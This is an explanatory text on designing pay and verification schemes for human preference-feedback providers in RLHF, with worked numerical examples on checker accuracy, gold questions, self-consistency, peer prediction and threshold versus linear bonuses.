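The last column is v(1 − r), the chance that a correct item is checked and wrongly failed. It grows quickly as accuracy falls, because less accurate checks make more mistakes and the principal also has to use them more often. With 80% accurate checks, a careful provider loses the pay on about 19% of items, and more than two thirds of those items are correct. With perfect checks, the provider loses the pay on under 6% of items. Below an accuracy of about 66%, the principal has to check everything. At 50%, checks are no better than a coin toss, so no amount of pay can make care worthwhile for the provider.

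Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, distinguish between punishing the innocent and letting the guilty go. If these errors have probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, the fine needed to deter a crime is proportional to 1/(1 − ε₁ − ε₂). When both probabilities equal 1 − r, this becomes 1/(2r − 1), as in the feedback example. The two errors weaken deterrence equally for people who care only about average outcomes, but wrongful punishment weakens it more for risk-averse people. The fine hurts them more if they are honest, because they end up poorer than a thief who is fined but keeps the proceeds.

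Rizzolli and Stanca tested this with students in Milan, who could take €10 from another participant and risk a €10 fine. When every thief was fined and nobody else was, 29.2% stole. When thieves had a 25% chance of escaping the fine and honest participants had a 25% chance of being fined, 77.1% stole. In a second experiment, 75.0% stole when half of thieves escaped the fine, and 91.7% stole when half of honest participants were fined. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted the starting money so that theft was worth the same to a risk-averse person in both cases, so resentment at unfair fines does not seem to explain it.

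These large effects occurred with the fine fixed at €10 in every version, so either set of errors made theft profitable by €5 on average. A principal who knows how often its checkers are wrong can raise pay or check more to preserve incentives.

With feedback, the principal may even profit when correct answers are wrongly failed. A strict checker who fails 20% of correct answers and a lenient one who passes 20% of wrong answers weaken incentives equally if neither makes other mistakes. In both cases, the best choice is a 63% verification rate and pay of $2.50. But a careful provider expects to earn 31 cents less per item under the strict checker, and the principal keeps the difference, so it has little reason to make the checker less strict. The principal loses this advantage when providers can easily leave. For the provider who could earn $3 elsewhere, a drop in checker accuracy from 100%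 to 80% raises the required pay from $3.63 to $4.04 and the verification rate from 34% to 52%.

Providers who keep their jobs can benefit from somewhat unreliable checks. In the main example, a careful provider's average gain per item rises from $1.61 to $1.85 as checker accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Mahzoon and colleagues study a case in which the agent chooses the measure that determines its pay. In their simple example, the agent picks a measure noisy enough to leave the principal no better off than if it had never paid for effort, and keeps the rest of the gain. Providers who help write the marking criteria may therefore prefer vague ones, although risk-averse providers would dislike losing pay for correct answers.

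### Using an unreliable check to correct answers

Mistaken checks also reduce the value of corrections. If an item has two possible answers and the principal always adopts the checker's, the accuracy of checked items becomes r. Checking then saves L(r − aH), while a perfect check would save L(1 − aH). A checker who is right 80% of the time should not overrule a careful provider who is right 90% of the time, because the provider is right in 69% of their disagreements if their mistakes are independent. The principal should keep the provider's answers or ask for another opinion, but it can still use the checker's verdicts to set pay, because careful work passes more often than careless work.

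More accurate checks can raise or lower the best verification rate. They strengthen the incentive, so the principal needs fewer of them, but they also make each correction more valuable, which is a reason to check more. With an error loss of $10, raising checker accuracy from 90% to 100% increases the best rate slightly, from about 63% to 65%. Pay falls from $2.50 to $1.94 because both effects reduce it.

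The table starts from perfect checks, an error loss of $10, a 65% verification rate and pay of $1.94. Each row changes accuracy by five points.

| Change | Verification rate | Pay | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work improves (aL) | Rises | Rises | 69%, $2.07 |
| Careful work improves (aH) | Falls | Rises if L(1 − aL) > k, otherwise falls | 56%, $1.97 |
| Both improve equally | Falls | Rises | 60%, $2.09 |
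| Checks get worse (r) | Rises if checks only set pay, but can fall if they also correct answers | Rises | 63%, $2.20 |

Easier items might raise the accuracy of careful and careless work equally. The gap between the two then stays the same, but checks find fewer mistakes, so the principal checks less and pays more.

These directions assume that the principal wants the same level of care before and after the change. In *Monitoring and Pay*, Allgulin and Ellingsen (2002) show that when monitoring becomes cheaper, an employer who wants a given level of effort monitors more and pays less. But the employer will typically also want more effort than before, and this can outweigh the saving on pay. Similarly, if checks become more accurate, a developer who once asked feedback providers to read both answers might ask them to verify every factual claim, and have to pay them more for it.

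### When to stop buying care

At some point, careful work costs more than it is worth. To find that point, suppose that an expert must check the items at $16 each and that an uncorrected mistake costs $25. Effort still costs 50 cents and careful work is still 90% accurate. The principal can pay for careful work, accept careless work without checking it, or have its checkers label everything. The table shows the cost per item of each choice, including the loss from remaining mistakes, if careless work needs no pay.

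| Accuracy without effort | Careful work | Careless work | Labelling by checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.59 | $12.50 | $16.00 |
| 55% | $11.14 | $11.25 | $16.00 |
| 60% | $11.82 | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| 70% | $13.87 | $7.50 | $16.00 |

The principal should stop paying for care once careless work is a little over 55% accurate. Just below that point, the principal checks about a third of items and pays $4.39, and just above it, the principal checks nothing. The accuracy of the feedback, including corrections, then drops from about 93% to 55%, even though careless work has become slightly more accurate and the principal's total cost has hardly changed. If the principal had to pay $1 for careless work, it would keep paying for care until careless work was about 58% accurate.

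Less accurate checks can also make careful work too expensive. If careless work is 50% accurate, the principal should stop paying for careful work once checker accuracy falls to about 87%, so it should not respond to every drop in that accuracy by checking more.

The principal often stops paying for effort while it is still worth more than it costs. In the simple model from Mahzoon and colleagues, a success is worth 1, effort costs c and careless work succeeds with probability p. Effort creates more value than it costs whenever c is below 1 − p, but the principal gains from buying it only if c is no more than (1 − p)². Suppose a success is worth $1, effort costs 10 cents and careless work succeeds 70% of the time. Effort adds 30 cents of value, but the principal would have to pay 33 cents to get it. The principal therefore accepts careless work, and the net gain of 20 cents is lost.

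The cost of checking can have the same result even when a check reveals exactly what the provider did. In an example from Saig and colleagues, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, and an inspection costs 1. If the customer has to inspect every time, the inspection and the provider's pay use up the full 2, so the customer gains nothing from good work. If the customer could trust the provider, good work would produce a net value of 1.

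Sreenivas and Larson calculate the highest cost at which a customer should still verify an AI agent's work every time. This limit is lower when the agent needs a larger share of the output's value before it will start. In their model, if that share is τ, the limit is (1 − √τ)² of the highest value the agent could produce. This is 64% if the agent needs a 4% share, and 25% if it needs a 25% share.

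### What happens when someone misjudges accuracy

The principal rarely knows these accuracies exactly, and some errors in its estimates do more harm than others. In the original example with $4 checks, suppose it believes that careless work is 50% accurate when the true figure is 70%. It checks 56% of items and pays $2.24, but care costs the provider 50 cents and raises expected pay by only 25 cents, so every provider becomes careless. The principal spends $4.10 an item on pay and checks, and gets feedback that is 70% accurate before corrections instead of the 90% it expected.

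If it makes the opposite mistake, it checks 79% of items and pays $3.16 when checking 56% and paying $2.24 would have been enough. This wastes $1.73 an item, but providers remain careful. Overestimating careless accuracy is therefore safer than underestimating it when mistakes in the feedback are expensive.

The cheapest contract is fragile because it makes care just barely worthwhile. If a principal offers it assuming that checks are perfect, providers will stop taking care even if the checks are 95% accurate. The principal can gain some protection by planning for a gap of 35 points instead of 40. This means checking 60% of items and paying $2.39, which costs 29 cents more per item. Providers then remain careful if careless accuracy is as high as 55% or checker accuracy is as low as 94%, but not if both happen.

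Real providers are unlikely to all become careless at once, because they differ in how tiring they find the work. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model one worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system and verify the result. In the basic model, the worker does best by always or never delegating, so a tiny difference in skill can switch the worker from one to the other. When they add a cost that rises increasingly fast with the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of it, and behaviour changes gradually with skill.

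Providers can also misjudge accuracy, and their effort depends on what they believe. If they think their quick answers are right 70% of the time, a contract designed for 50% will fail even if the principal's figure is correct. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI system's accuracy delegate too much and their work gets worse in more cases, while those who underestimate it do more by hand and miss some of the benefits. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues that such misperceptions affect where workers put their effort, and therefore whether a more capable AI system improves the joint result.

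To measure careless accuracy, the principal could give some providers flat pay for a while and check a sample of their work. Some would still work carefully out of pride or habit, so the sample would probably overstate how accurate careless work is. A contract based on that estimate would cost more than necessary, but it would give providers a stronger reason to be careful. The principal could also show providers their own results, so that those who overrate their quick answers can see how many are wrong.

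## Checking feedback that has no agreed right answer

The formulas so far treat every item of feedback as right or wrong. But the principal usually checks a preference item by asking an expert to make the same comparison, and the expert can disagree with a provider who read both answers carefully. Suppose a user asks how to comfort a friend whose dog has died, and 60% of careful readers prefer a model answer of three warm sentences to a page of practical advice. Two careful readers picked at random will disagree 48% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose by tossing a coin, so a disagreement on this item is almost no evidence of carelessness.

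The principal can still learn something about how carefully a provider works by looking at many items together. It can compare the provider's choices with those of an expert or other providers, with the provider's own earlier choices, or with the answers to a few very clear questions.

### Comparing a provider with an expert

Liu and colleagues work out how often a provider and an expert will agree. As before, a provider with commitment level η treats that share of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, and p is the share of careful people who would choose the first answer. Let q be the probability that the expert would choose it. When the provider tosses a coin, the two agree half the time, whatever the expert thinks. When the provider is careful, they agree with probability

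pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

Over all items, the probability of agreement is therefore

(1 + mη)/2,

where m, the informativeness of a check, is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½). It is close to 1 when one answer is so clearly better that nearly everyone, including the expert, chooses it. It is close to 0 when careful people are evenly split or the expert could go either way.

If careful people split 90 to 10 and the expert chooses as one of them would, m is 0.64 and a fully committed provider agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If the expert instead has unusual tastes and picks the popular answer only 30% of the time, m is −0.32 and the same provider agrees with the expert 34% of the time, less often than a coin toss would.

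Careful work raises the chance of passing a check by m/2, which replaces (2r − 1)Δ in the earlier formulas. Suppose again that effort costs 50 cents and a check costs $4. With a 90 to 10 split, the principal should check 63% of items and pay $2.50, just as it would with a checker who is right 90% of the time. With a 60 to 40 split, m/2 is only 0.02, so the principal would have to check every item and pay $25 for each. Checks also lose most of their value as corrections, because an expert who overrules a careful provider only replaces one person's taste with another's.

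A principal may also want to judge a provider's overall commitment, for example when deciding whether to keep them. The table shows roughly how many checks the principal needs to tell a fully committed provider from one who is careful on 80% of items, with a 10% chance of misjudging either. The expert again chooses as a careful member of the population would.

| How careful people split | m | Agreement at 80% commitment | Agreement at full commitment | Checks needed |
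|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 to 3 | 0.88 | 85.3% | 94.2% | 75 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.64 | 75.6% | 82.0% | 265 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.36 | 64.4% | 68.0% | 1,100 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.04 | 51.6% | 52.0% | 100,000 |

The error in an estimate of commitment from n checks is proportional to 1/(m√n), so halving m quadruples the number of checks needed for the same precision.

Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for four real preference datasets. Three of them, PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, required 100 to 500 checked items to bring the two chances of error down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. These figures are lower bounds because the calculation assumes the checker knows exactly how the population would split on every item, which no real expert does.

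Checking this much can defeat the purpose of hiring providers. Liu and colleagues imagine a provider who labels 1,000 items a week and a company that assesses every provider weekly. The company's experts would have to examine a few hundred items per provider each week. A company that can afford this could have its experts label the data themselves, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

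This objection is weaker if the company assesses people less often. Over three months the same provider labels about 13,000 items, so 300 checks would cover only 2% of them. But the company would take three months to notice a careless provider, and the provider's commitment could change in the meantime.

### Showing the same item twice

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the expert with the provider's own second opinion. The principal slips some items into the provider's queue twice and counts how often the two choices match. A provider who tosses coins matches half the time. A careful provider matches except with probability δ/2, where δ measures honest inconsistency, meaning how often a careful person effectively guesses. The probability of a match is

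(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2,

so the informativeness of this check is m = 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.05, a fully committed provider repeats 97.5% of their choices, and one who is careful on 80% of items repeats 88%. The principal can tell them apart, by the standard used in the table, by paying for about 42 repeat labels, without an expert. Doing the same with expert checks takes 265 of them when careful people split 90 to 10.

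Self-consistency gives more information per check than the expert when 1 − δ is greater than the expert's m. With a 90 to 10 split, the expert does better only if careful providers contradict themselves on more than 18% of repeated items. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, self-consistency had the largest advantage on PKU, where careful people often split almost evenly, and a smaller one on datasets with clearer choices, such as Skywork.

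The advantage of self-consistency depends on why careful people disagree. Suppose they split 60 to 40 because 60% firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones. Each person will then repeat their choice nearly every time, so δ is small. If instead each person picks the short answer 60% of the time, a careful provider's two choices match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, the same as their chance of agreeing with a similar expert. In general, if each person chooses the first answer with probability p each time they see the item, 1 − δ equals 4(p − ½)², the same as the expert's m. Self-consistency then has no statistical advantage, although it is still cheaper.

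Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for a careful provider. Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for questions about values. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. They also point out that someone with a real but weak preference, who would choose the first answer in 75% of contexts, would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time. But they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A principal could estimate δ separately for clear and contested items by giving people it already trusts the same items more than once.

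Liu and colleagues' formula also makes the favourable assumption that, when an item is shown twice, the chance of the two choices matching depends only on whether the provider was careful the first time. If a provider decides afresh each time whether to be careful, they are careful both times on only a share η² of repeated items, and the probability of a match becomes (1 + (1 − δ)η²)/2. With δ = 0.05, a provider who is careful on 80% of items (η = 0.8) would match 80.4% of the time. A principal using the original formula would conclude that the provider was careful on only 64% of items.

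Providers who remember their answers cause the opposite error. If a provider who answers by coin toss remembers half of the repeated items and gives the same answers to those, they will match on 75% of items instead of 50%. If careful providers remember just as much, m falls from 1 − δ to (1 − δ)/2. The principal can leave more time between the two showings, but honest opinions may also change in that time.

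A provider can defeat the check by following a trivial rule. Someone who always picks the first answer matches 100% of the time, while a fully careful provider with δ of 0.05 matches 97.5%, so a bonus for consistency would pay the careful provider less. The principal can catch this by swapping the order of the two answers on the second showing, so that someone who always picks the first answer contradicts themselves every time. Swapping doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer answer, so the principal also needs some items on which it knows that the longer answer is worse.

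A provider can also be consistent without judging what the principal wants judged. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be careful and perfectly consistent, and the principal would discover the difference only by asking how they understood the question or by comparing patterns of answers across groups.

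### Adding questions with known answers

A principal can make checks more informative by choosing items on which it already knows what careful people would say. These gold questions are common in surveys and older labelling work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two criteria for using them with preference data. First, nearly all careful people should give the same answer, so that a mismatch is unlikely to be an honest difference of taste. Second, a gold question should look like an ordinary item, or providers can take care only on the gold questions.

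Liu, Cai and colleagues find such questions by running an existing reward model over the unlabelled items and picking those where its confidence is highest. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time on the top tenth of items by confidence. They suggest that experts then remove unsuitable questions. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because a very small set leaves the system open to attack, for instance by providers who tell each other which questions to look out for.

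They tested the second criterion with 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, as in many online surveys. The remaining seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them.

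| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the provider what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, as the theory predicts. But the two gaps differ by only about four points, which is less than a third of one comparison per person, and each version had just 45 participants. The experiment also had no group without gold questions, so it gives no evidence on whether gold questions make providers more careful. People who missed a gold question were right on about four in five of the other items, so a principal who dismissed anyone who missed one would lose a lot of useful work.

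High certainty has a drawback if careless people glance at items instead of tossing coins. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe a second model of carelessness, in which low commitment shrinks the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores. A provider with commitment θ prefers the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θ(s₁ − s₂))).

Such a provider makes most of their mistakes on close calls. The gold questions in the experiment were about as clear as a question that 99.99% of careful people answer the same way. On such a question, a provider who is careful on half of all items and tosses a coin on the rest is right 75% of the time. A provider in the second model with a commitment of one half is right 99% of the time, so the principal would hardly ever catch them. On an item where careful people split 90 to 10, this second provider picks the popular answer 75% of the time, 15 points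 less often than with full commitment. Moderately clear questions would then be better than extremely clear ones for detecting low commitment, but careful providers would also miss more of them.

Real providers probably do some of both. Several participants in the experiment missed a question with an almost certain answer, which is hard to explain if careless people make mistakes only on close questions. A principal that doesn't know which kind of carelessness it faces could mix very clear and moderately clear gold questions. It could also include questions where a tempting shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, gives the wrong result. A later section covers sentinel tasks, which apply this idea against providers who copy an AI assistant.

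### Paying providers for agreeing with one another

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that compare providers with each other, so the principal needs neither an expert nor a known answer. In the simplest version, two providers see the same item and each earns a bonus if their choices match. Suppose careful people split 90 to 10 between two options. If the other provider is careful, a careful choice matches 82% of the time and a coin toss 50%. A large enough bonus therefore makes care worthwhile if each provider expects the other to be careful. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

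The same bonus creates other equilibria. If everyone always picks the first answer, every pair matches and nobody has to read anything. A provider who started reading carefully would put in more effort and earn less. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium, and here it pays providers more than honest reporting does.

Later schemes remove this particular temptation by comparing choices across several items. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes one that gives each provider a point for a match on the same item and subtracts the rate at which the two providers' choices match on different items. If everyone always picks the first answer, choices match on different items too, and the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Careful providers score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, assuming the popular answer comes first half the time.

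Gao and colleagues show that this is not enough, because providers can notice more than one thing about an item. A student grading an essay can see its length and spelling mistakes at a glance, and a feedback provider can see which answer is longer. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always match on the same item and match half the time on different ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is higher than the 0.32 they would score by judging carefully, and it takes almost no effort.

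They prove a general version of this result. Suppose a scheme sets pay only from providers' reports, without advance knowledge of how careful opinions are distributed. If care takes effort, then in some setting every provider is better off when they all report a superficial feature than when they all give careful opinions. The scheme cannot distinguish between the two kinds of report. The result does not imply that providers will coordinate in this way in every setting, or that they will find the reporting rule that pays most.

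Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary of the same work, cites three studies in which people reported honestly and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. It also considers whether a large class could agree to grade on one superficial feature. Students may not need to agree, because several features together, such as length, references and vocabulary, can lead them to similar grades. Feedback providers who never speak to each other could similarly come to favour long, tidy answers.

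Researchers are still looking for better schemes, including some designed for RLHF. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed one, called Acyclic Peer Agreement, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025). They define three properties that a good scheme should have, concerning uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort. They have not yet shown that their scheme has all three, but they "hope to prove" that it does.

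Some feedback providers care about more than their average score. For example, someone who needs to reach a certain score to keep their job might prefer a dishonest strategy that lowers their average but gives them a better chance of reaching it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore ask for a stronger guarantee: for any given score, honesty should give at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. They find that no existing scheme naturally provides this without strong assumptions. One remedy is to use each score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.7 gives a 70% chance. Since the only outcomes are winning and losing, everyone prefers the higher chance of winning. But pay then depends more on luck, and often reflects differences in quality less well. Zhang and colleagues also designed a scheme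 that provably gives the guarantee when there are two possible answers, as in a simple comparison.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings. Each provider is paid according to how many pairs of answers they rank in the same order as one randomly chosen peer does. If one ranks three answers A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs. The scheme is meant to keep providers honest when they have to reduce a detailed opinion of each answer to a ranking. Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences, where its payments were more sensitive to quality than those of the other schemes they tried.

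### Why a few true checks can do better

Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using a limited number of trusted evaluations, such as grades from a teaching assistant. In both, the principal checks an item with some probability and rewards the provider for agreeing with the trusted evaluation. When the principal doesn't check, one method uses peer prediction and the other pays a fixed amount. They prove that the fixed payment needs no more checks than any suitable peer prediction scheme they knew of, and often fewer, even though peer prediction also gives providers an incentive on unchecked items.

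For example, suppose careful work costs 50 cents per item, matching the trusted evaluation earns $5, careful people split 90 to 10, and length is unrelated to quality. On a checked item, a careful provider matches 82% of the time, and someone who always picks the longer answer matches 50% of the time. Care therefore raises expected pay by $1.60 per checked item. If unchecked items earn a fixed payment, care is worthwhile when the principal checks at least 0.50/1.60, or about 31%, of items.

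Suppose the principal uses peer prediction on unchecked items and everyone else picks the longer answer. A provider who starts reading carefully gains $1.60 on each checked item but loses $2.50 on each unchecked one, because careful answers match the others only half the time. The principal would have to check about 73% of items before a single provider had a reason to start reading carefully. It would have to check 56% just to make providers better off when they all read carefully than when they all pick the longer answer. The bonus for matching peers makes providers follow the group, and the checks first have to overcome that pressure. With a fixed payment, each provider's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

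Gao and colleagues also report that a peer-grading system of this kind, with checks and fixed credit, worked well over three years in a large class. But they compare the two schemes only by the number of checks and treat rewards as free, which suits course grades better than wages. A developer would also have to compare the wages each scheme requires.

Trusted evaluations are also less useful for preferences than for essays. Gao and colleagues assume that an evaluation is noisy but unbiased, which makes sense if an essay has a true quality. When opinion splits 60 to 40, a rater who takes care is only two percentage points more likely to match a similar expert. With a $5 bonus for matching, care would add 10 cents to the rater's expected pay, so it would not be worth 50 cents of effort even if the principal checked everything. Checks need items with clear answers, and the principal could use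 gold questions for this.

### Providers who want to influence the model

A provider can also be careful but dishonest. Someone who wants the finished model to favour a political view or a certain style may read every answer closely and then exaggerate or misreport their preference. They can still be consistent and answer every gold question correctly, because misreporting on those would achieve little.

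Averaging opinions gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer sets the formality of a model's writing, on a scale from 0 to 10, to the average of three people's stated ideals. If the three people want 3, 4 and 5, honest reports give 4. The third person can raise the result to 5 by claiming to want 8. If the developer used the middle value instead, the result would be 4 whether that person said 5 or 8.

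*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for whole models. It shows that existing RLHF methods give providers reasons to misreport, and that a single strategic provider can move the result arbitrarily far from what would be best for everyone together. But any method that makes honesty always the best strategy must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of providers. The paper proposes a method based on the median that makes honesty approximately the best strategy. If the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, this method also approaches the best model as the numbers of providers and items grow.

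Payments could also discourage misreporting. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a rule that charges people for their reports so that honesty is each person's best choice, whatever the others report. The paper suggests that a public agency could impose the charges through taxes, or a large company through negative payments. Limited liability makes the charges difficult to impose on hired providers.

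The worst cases matter less for a developer who pools work from thousands of contractors. Each contractor usually has little influence on the model and, if they work for the money, little reason to seek it. The worst cases matter more when a panel of ten specialists judges all the medical or legal answers, because each specialist supplies a tenth of the data and may have firm views about how the model should advise people.

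## Turning a sample of checks into pay

A check of any kind usually results in a pass or a fail. The earlier formulas based the pay for each item on the check of that item. A principal can instead base the pay for a whole period, such as a week, on the number of passes in n checks. Each check then affects much more money, and good and bad luck partly cancel out across the checks.

Two simple rules can turn a sample of checks into pay. A threshold bonus adds a fixed sum to base pay if the provider passes enough checks. Linear pay adds a sum for every passed check.

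### The principal's problem

In the model of Liu and colleagues, a provider labels a fixed number of items and chooses a commitment level η from 0 to 1. Pay of w is worth U(w) to the provider, and effort reduces this by C(η), leaving U(w) − C(η). Each equal increase in commitment is at least as tiring as the one before. The provider is risk-averse, so they prefer certain pay to a gamble with the same average. The principal gets V(η) − w, where V(η) is the value of the data.

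The payment rule must still meet the participation and incentive conditions. Here the provider must expect at least u from the job as a whole, and η must be the level they would choose under that rule.

In the benchmark case, the principal can see η, so it writes η into the contract and pays a flat wage that just covers C(η) + u. When η is hidden, pay has to depend on checks, whose results are partly luck. A risk-averse provider wants extra pay for bearing that risk, so the principal falls short of the benchmark. A risk-neutral provider wants nothing extra, and linear pay then reaches the benchmark with a single check.

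For example, suppose a provider labels 1,000 items a week and effort costs them $500η². Full commitment then costs an average of 50 cents an item, and at η = 0.9 one more percentage point costs $9. The principal wants η = 0.9 and could get it for a flat $2,000 if it could see η. The provider would give up about $5 to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers their pay by $100.

### How much one check reveals

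A provider passes a check with probability p = (1 + mη)/2, where m is the informativeness of the check, as worked out above for experts and repeated items. A rise in η moves this probability at a rate of m/2, while luck gives each result a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information in one check:

I = (m/2)² / [p(1 − p)] = m² / (1 − m²η²).

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. At η = 0.9, a check with m = 0.9 has I ≈ 2.36, and a check with m = 0.4 has I ≈ 0.18. If the expert chooses as careful people do, these values of m correspond to items on which careful people split about 97 to 3 and 82 to 18. With linear pay, 50 checks of the clearer items are as useful to the principal as about 640 checks of the more contested ones.

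### What linear pay costs

With 50 checks and m = 0.9, one more percentage point of commitment raises the expected number of passes by 0.225. The principal therefore needs to pay about $40 per pass to make that point worth $9 to the provider. A provider at η = 0.9 expects about 45 passes, worth $1,810, so base pay of roughly $190 brings the expected total to about $2,000.

Luck moves the provider's weekly pay by about $83 in a typical week. In general, the variance of linear pay is s²/(I·n), where s is the cost to the provider of one more unit of commitment, here $900. The provider wants extra pay of about ρ/2 times this variance, where ρ measures risk aversion and is 0.001 in the example. The shortfall is therefore about

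ρs² / (2·I·n),

or $3.40 a week. With 50 checks at m = 0.4, it is about $44.

Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall under linear pay shrinks in proportion to 1/(I·n), and that no payment rule can make it shrink at a faster rate. Pay that responds to effort must also respond to luck, and the Cramér-Rao bound, a result from statistics, gives the minimum variance in pay for a given response to effort. Liu and colleagues do not prove that linear pay is the cheapest rule for any particular n.

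The shortfall can be small even with few checks. In Liu and colleagues' simulated example, m is 0.98, the benchmark commitment level is 94% and the shortfall under linear pay is about 0.0123/n. The principal's net gain at the benchmark is about 0.30, so with ten checks the shortfall is about 0.4% of that gain.

Weak checks make linear pay awkward to write down. With 50 checks at m = 0.4, the principal has to pay $90 per pass, and a provider at η = 0.9 expects 34 passes, worth $3,060, so base pay would have to be about −$1,060. The same rule is more acceptable if the principal describes it as $1,190 for 25 passes, with $90 added for each pass above 25 and $90 deducted for each pass below. Pay falls below zero only for someone who passes fewer than 12 checks, which rarely happens even to someone who answers by tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues assume pay can vary widely enough for rules like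 this, although limited liability can prevent it.

### Why a threshold bonus leaves more risk

With 50 checks at m = 0.9, the best threshold bonus in the example goes to providers who pass at least 42. The bonus has to be worth about $801 to the provider. A pay cut hurts a risk-averse person more than its size suggests, so a cash bonus of $604 on top of base pay of about $1,432 is enough.

One more percentage point of commitment gives the provider a better chance of the bonus. The table shows what that better chance is worth to them and what the extra commitment costs them.

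| Commitment level | Gain from one more point | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.21 | $3.00 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 75% | $27.50 | $7.50 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 100% | $0.39 | $10.00 |

The gain from a little more care follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks near the pass mark. A provider far below the mark will almost certainly miss the bonus and one far above it will almost certainly get it, so a little more care changes little for either. The gain equals the cost at both 50% and 90%, but a provider at 50% does better by moving in either direction. The provider therefore settles at 90%, on the right-hand slope of the bell.

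More checks make the bell taller and narrower. If the principal used 800 checks and kept the bonus and the 84% pass mark unchanged, the provider could safely move closer to the mark and would cut commitment from 90% to about 82%. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the pass mark so that the provider still runs some risk of missing it.

Liu and colleagues calculate that risk. The peak of the bell grows like √n while the cost of extra commitment stays the same, so the provider settles past the peak, where the bell has fallen to a height that does not grow with n. At that point, the expected pass rate exceeds the pass mark by an amount proportional to √(log n / n). The chance of scoring exactly the pass mark is proportional to 1/n, and adding up the chances of all the lower scores gives a risk of missing the bonus proportional to 1/√(n·log n).

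The bonus can't shrink towards zero as n grows, because it has to outweigh the whole cost of effort. Otherwise the provider would do better to make no effort and answer at random. The shortfall therefore shrinks only as fast as the risk of missing the bonus, in proportion to 1/√(I·n·log n). The table gives the best threshold bonus in the example for three numbers of checks.

| Checks | Pass mark | Chance that a provider at 90% misses the bonus | Extra weekly pay, threshold bonus | Extra weekly pay, linear |
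|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 (84%) | 4.4% | $9.30 | $3.40 |
| 200 | 174 (87%) | 4.0% | $3.10 | $0.85 |
| 800 | 707 (88%) | 2.0% | $1.35 | $0.22 |

Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the same slow rate applies beyond pass-or-fail checks, for example when a provider writes answers and the principal scores each one for quality. A threshold on the estimated commitment level then creates a similar bell.

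### When effort comes in a few levels

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, reached the opposite ranking in a model where the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. The shortfall under the best threshold bonus then shrinks exponentially with the number of checks, n, which is as fast as any payment rule can achieve. The shortfall under linear pay still shrinks only like 1/n.

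Suppose the provider can only work at η = 0.9 or toss coins on everything. With 50 checks at m = 0.9, the principal could set the pass mark at 35. A provider working at η = 0.9 would miss it about once in 100,000 weeks, and one tossing coins would reach it about 0.3% of the time. The bonus carries almost no risk because the provider cannot choose to work just hard enough to reach 35.

Frick and colleagues find that the pass mark should be as lenient as it can be while still giving workers an incentive to be careful. A committed worker has to be paid for the risk of failing by bad luck, while an occasional lucky pass for a careless worker weakens the incentive only slightly. They cite Joseph and Kalwani's 1998 survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers received one.

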